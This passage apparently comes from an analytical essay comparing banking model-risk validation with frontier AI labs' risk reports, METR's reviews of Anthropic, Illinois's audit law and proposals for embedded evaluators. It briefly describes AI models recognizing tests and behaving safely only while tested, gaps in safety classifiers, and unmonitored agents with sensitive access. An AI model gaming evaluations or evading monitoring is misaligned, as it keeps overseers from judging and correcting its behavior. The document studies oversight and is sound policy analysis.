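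Banks have also begun to adapt the routine to language models. In *Model Risk Management for Generative AI In Financial Institutions*, Bhattacharyya, Yu and colleagues (2025), who work at Wells Fargo but write for themselves, explain how a bank's validators could apply SR 11-7 to generative AI. The bank starts with a particular use, such as summarizing customers' complaint calls, rates its risk, then puts the model through the usual testing and validation. Although it doesn't prove that this procedure prevents losses, the paper makes it hard to argue that validation can't handle a model that writes text and may answer the same question differently each time.

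### The six elements compared

Much of the comparison below relies on Anthropic, which publishes unusually detailed accounts of its own risks. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the limits of the report's argument.

| Element | Nearest practice at AI labs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models, their uses and their owners | Model cards, and risk reports that cover some unreleased models | Cards usually appear at release, after staff have begun using a model, and outsiders can't see a complete list |
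| Independent validation before use | Internal review before staff use a model, and tests by outside evaluators | Outsiders often report after the release and can't stop it |
| Conceptual soundness | A written argument that the risk is low, divided into claims | Researchers have no accepted theory of why a trained model behaves as it does |
| Ongoing monitoring | Automated checks on internal use, and classifiers that screen for dangerous requests | Coverage has holes, and a lab can't monitor weights that people have downloaded |
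| Outcomes analysis | Incident reports and searches of old transcripts | Labs seldom make numerical predictions, and catastrophes are too rare to count |
| Audit | Outside evaluators who check whether a lab follows its own policy | The practice is new and mostly voluntary, and auditors have no settled standards |

Anthropic divides its written argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend) into eight main claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A validator can challenge these claims one at a time, as a bank's validator would challenge the assumptions behind a bond model. But several claims end in phrases such as "somewhat unlikely", which no later result could show to be wrong.

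Monitoring has failed in ways that a bank examiner would recognize. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for security professionals, notes that Anthropic overlooked a gap in its classifiers for eleven months. After disclosing the gap, the company judged the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons to be higher than it had before. We know about the gap because Anthropic published it, so it doesn't show that other labs monitor better.

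Independent validation is harder to achieve when there is too much work for people to do. A bank wouldn't accept a model as its own validator, but Anthropic has used Claude to check Claude. After finding the fourth incident, it widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, more than any human team could read, and Anthropic used Claude to review those. The August report also includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment.

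### Too few failures to count

A bank can compare its value-at-risk (VaR) model with a new trading result every trading day. A lab that wants to show its model will almost never contribute to a catastrophe has no comparable record of outcomes, so it has to rely mainly on tests that end without harm.

Suppose each test has a chance p of ending in a serious failure, and n independent tests produce no failures at all. The chance of that clean record is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, the highest failure rate consistent with it is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

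(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A trading desk with no exceptions in 250 days has shown only that its exception rate is probably below 1.2%. That is useful for a model that is supposed to be wrong on 1% of days. To show that a failure rate is below one in a million, a lab needs about three million tests without a failure, or about 4.7 million in all if one test fails. Even one in a million isn't very strict, because if people made a million requests of the relevant kind each day, the model would still fail about once a day.

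Banks have the same difficulty with rare losses. International capital rules for loans are based on a loss that a bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand, and confirming that figure would take 3,000 years without a loss that large. Validators rely instead on stress tests and on knowledge of why borrowers default. So the lack of a record doesn't by itself rule out validation, but it makes validation depend more on the other elements.

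A large lab could feasibly run three million tests, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts suggests, but making those tests independent and representative of real use is much harder. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, largely because the wider search included many transcripts in which the model probably couldn't reach an outside system. All four incidents came from tests built by the same outside partner and from the same kind of mistake, so they don't count as four independent failures.

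People who misuse a model don't choose their requests at random. If each varied attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of getting past the model's safeguards, a program that makes a million attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Models may also recognize tests, as DeepSeek's often seemed to. This was METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in a March review (METR, 2026), because recognizing tests could make the alignment results look too good. Suppose a model recognizes 80% of tests and always behaves safely in those. Three million clean tests would then include only 600,000 informative ones, and the bound would rise from one in a million to five in a million. If the model can always tell a test from real use, the three million tests provide no evidence about its behavior in real use. VaR models can't recognize tests, but the software in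 Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted.

### Three mismatches with banking

A bank approves a model for a stated use, but a lab sells a general-purpose model to students, hospitals and, unknowingly, criminals. Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that even bank staff can easily take a general-purpose model beyond its approved uses. They respond by validating each use separately, which an AI lab can't do for millions of customers. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses. They add that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organizations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

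However, a lab can do this for its own use of its models. It knows which employees run AI agents, for what purpose and with access to which systems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz lists lapses that Anthropic disclosed, including a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. A bank-style inventory might have caught this, because someone would have had to record what the agents could reach and who was responsible for them. Bank validation would probably transfer best to internal use, where it would cover agents working close to a lab's weights and training systems.

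A second mismatch concerns conceptual soundness. Aircraft makers can't show through testing alone that a design has at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, since a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years. Instead, they combine knowledge of how each part fails with an analysis of how those failures could add up. AI labs have no method as reliable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a lack of stable scientific consensus, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to check the data behind a large language model. For banks, Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest reviewing the published research on the model, justifying its selection, and comparing it with alternatives. That is sensible for a buyer, but a lab with a new model has no published research on it to consult.

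In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) concludes that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She sees valuable roles for outside evaluators, but points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may only show that training taught a model to pass them. This is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to hiring validators, whose job includes refusing approval when the evidence is poor. JPMorgan's reviewers had good grounds to refuse approval but lacked the standing to do so.

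The third mismatch is the definition of harm. In the Wells Fargo method, a model's risk rating depends partly on how much its errors could hurt the business, including by upsetting customers and regulators. Harm to other people counts only if it also hurts the business, much as in the supervisors' guidance. Ziosi and colleagues instead give priority to an international guide on product safety, which defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. A lab could use this definition within the banks' procedure, but its validators would then need to know about biology and crime as well as software.

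### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the longest-running attempt at something like effective challenge. Bowman, Wagner et al. (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with two reviews, one by colleagues and one by METR. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* then extended the idea to agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

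*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After they saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, its monitoring looked weaker to them than the public evidence had suggested. An approval that depends on the models' limited abilities will stop being valid as the models improve.

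METR had fairly good incentives. It is a nonprofit with a reputation to protect, and it published an unflattering verdict. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR's staff are specialists, but they based the review, which they called "relatively lightweight", solely on Anthropic's report, like a validator who reads the developer's documents without running the model.

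The review was weakest on influence. It came out three months after the date it covered, and METR had no power to restrict the models. METR's earlier reviews did have some effect, but on a document, whereas bank supervisors look for cases in which validation changed a model. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the report.

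METR's access has since improved. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have "employee-like access". *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers received company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. Anthropic gave up its veto and can demand redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

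The first results under high access, published on 5 November, covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They appeared under looser terms that let the company redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

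Access let METR make one correction that outsiders couldn't have made. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's private estimate was just below two, with more uncertainty than the public wording implied. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers have to take much of the rest on trust, and Cotra argues that a field can't develop safety standards from judgements that others can't examine.

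Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The October verdict counts against the idea that friendship has made METR lenient. The point about authority is harder to answer, since Anthropic granted the access voluntarily.

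### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the auditor must examine a model's risks and the measures against them, and the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days. The law covers companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). That threshold probably excludes the Technology Innovation Institute and the Swiss universities, which give their models away.

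The auditors' incentives will be mixed. Neither side is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, but the developer still hires the auditor, who will presumably want to be rehired the next year. Competence is a bigger problem. The law calls for generally accepted auditing standards, and AI safety has none. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) reports that CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, sees no credible system of independent auditors yet. CCIA's members would rather not pay for audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's plan for outside assessors, finding that most of what the plan needed "has yet to be built".

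The audits' influence will depend mostly on publicity. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company just above the threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Labs will also release many models before the annual audit covers them, though an audit could still force a lab to admit that it hadn't followed its own framework.

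### Evaluators inside the lab

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators permanent access. The evaluators would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei cited the supervisors who work inside large banks as a precedent. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) made the use of such evaluators one of five principles for a law.

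A resident bank examiner works for a government agency, and the bank can't choose or dismiss her. Evaluators at Anthropic are in a weaker position for now. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that the company is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed a team, while saying that pooled or government money would be better. Payment alone need not undermine an evaluator's independence, since the OCC is also funded largely by fees from the banks it supervises. A lab's power to pick a more lenient evaluator is more harmful. The Decoder reports that the legislative framework Anthropic published in June 2026 included a system for rating and assigning evaluators to prevent labs from doing so.

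AI evaluators may understand AI better than many bank examiners understand derivatives, but there are very few of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Access alone isn't enough, since the OCC had dozens of examiners inside JPMorgan in 2012 and still failed to follow up on the London Whale's limit breaches.

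The November proposal would change influence the most. Amodei wants the government to be able to block risky training, and he wants labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would give evaluators time to report before the lab relies on the model, which METR's reviews have lacked. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes Amodei as saying that obeying the law shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. The lab would then have to pay for outsiders' losses, at least when victims can trace those losses to it.

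These proposals suit a private lab in a country with an independent regulator. At DeepSeek, an evaluator would need enough backing to overrule Liang. At Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government examiner would work for the same government that sponsors the lab.
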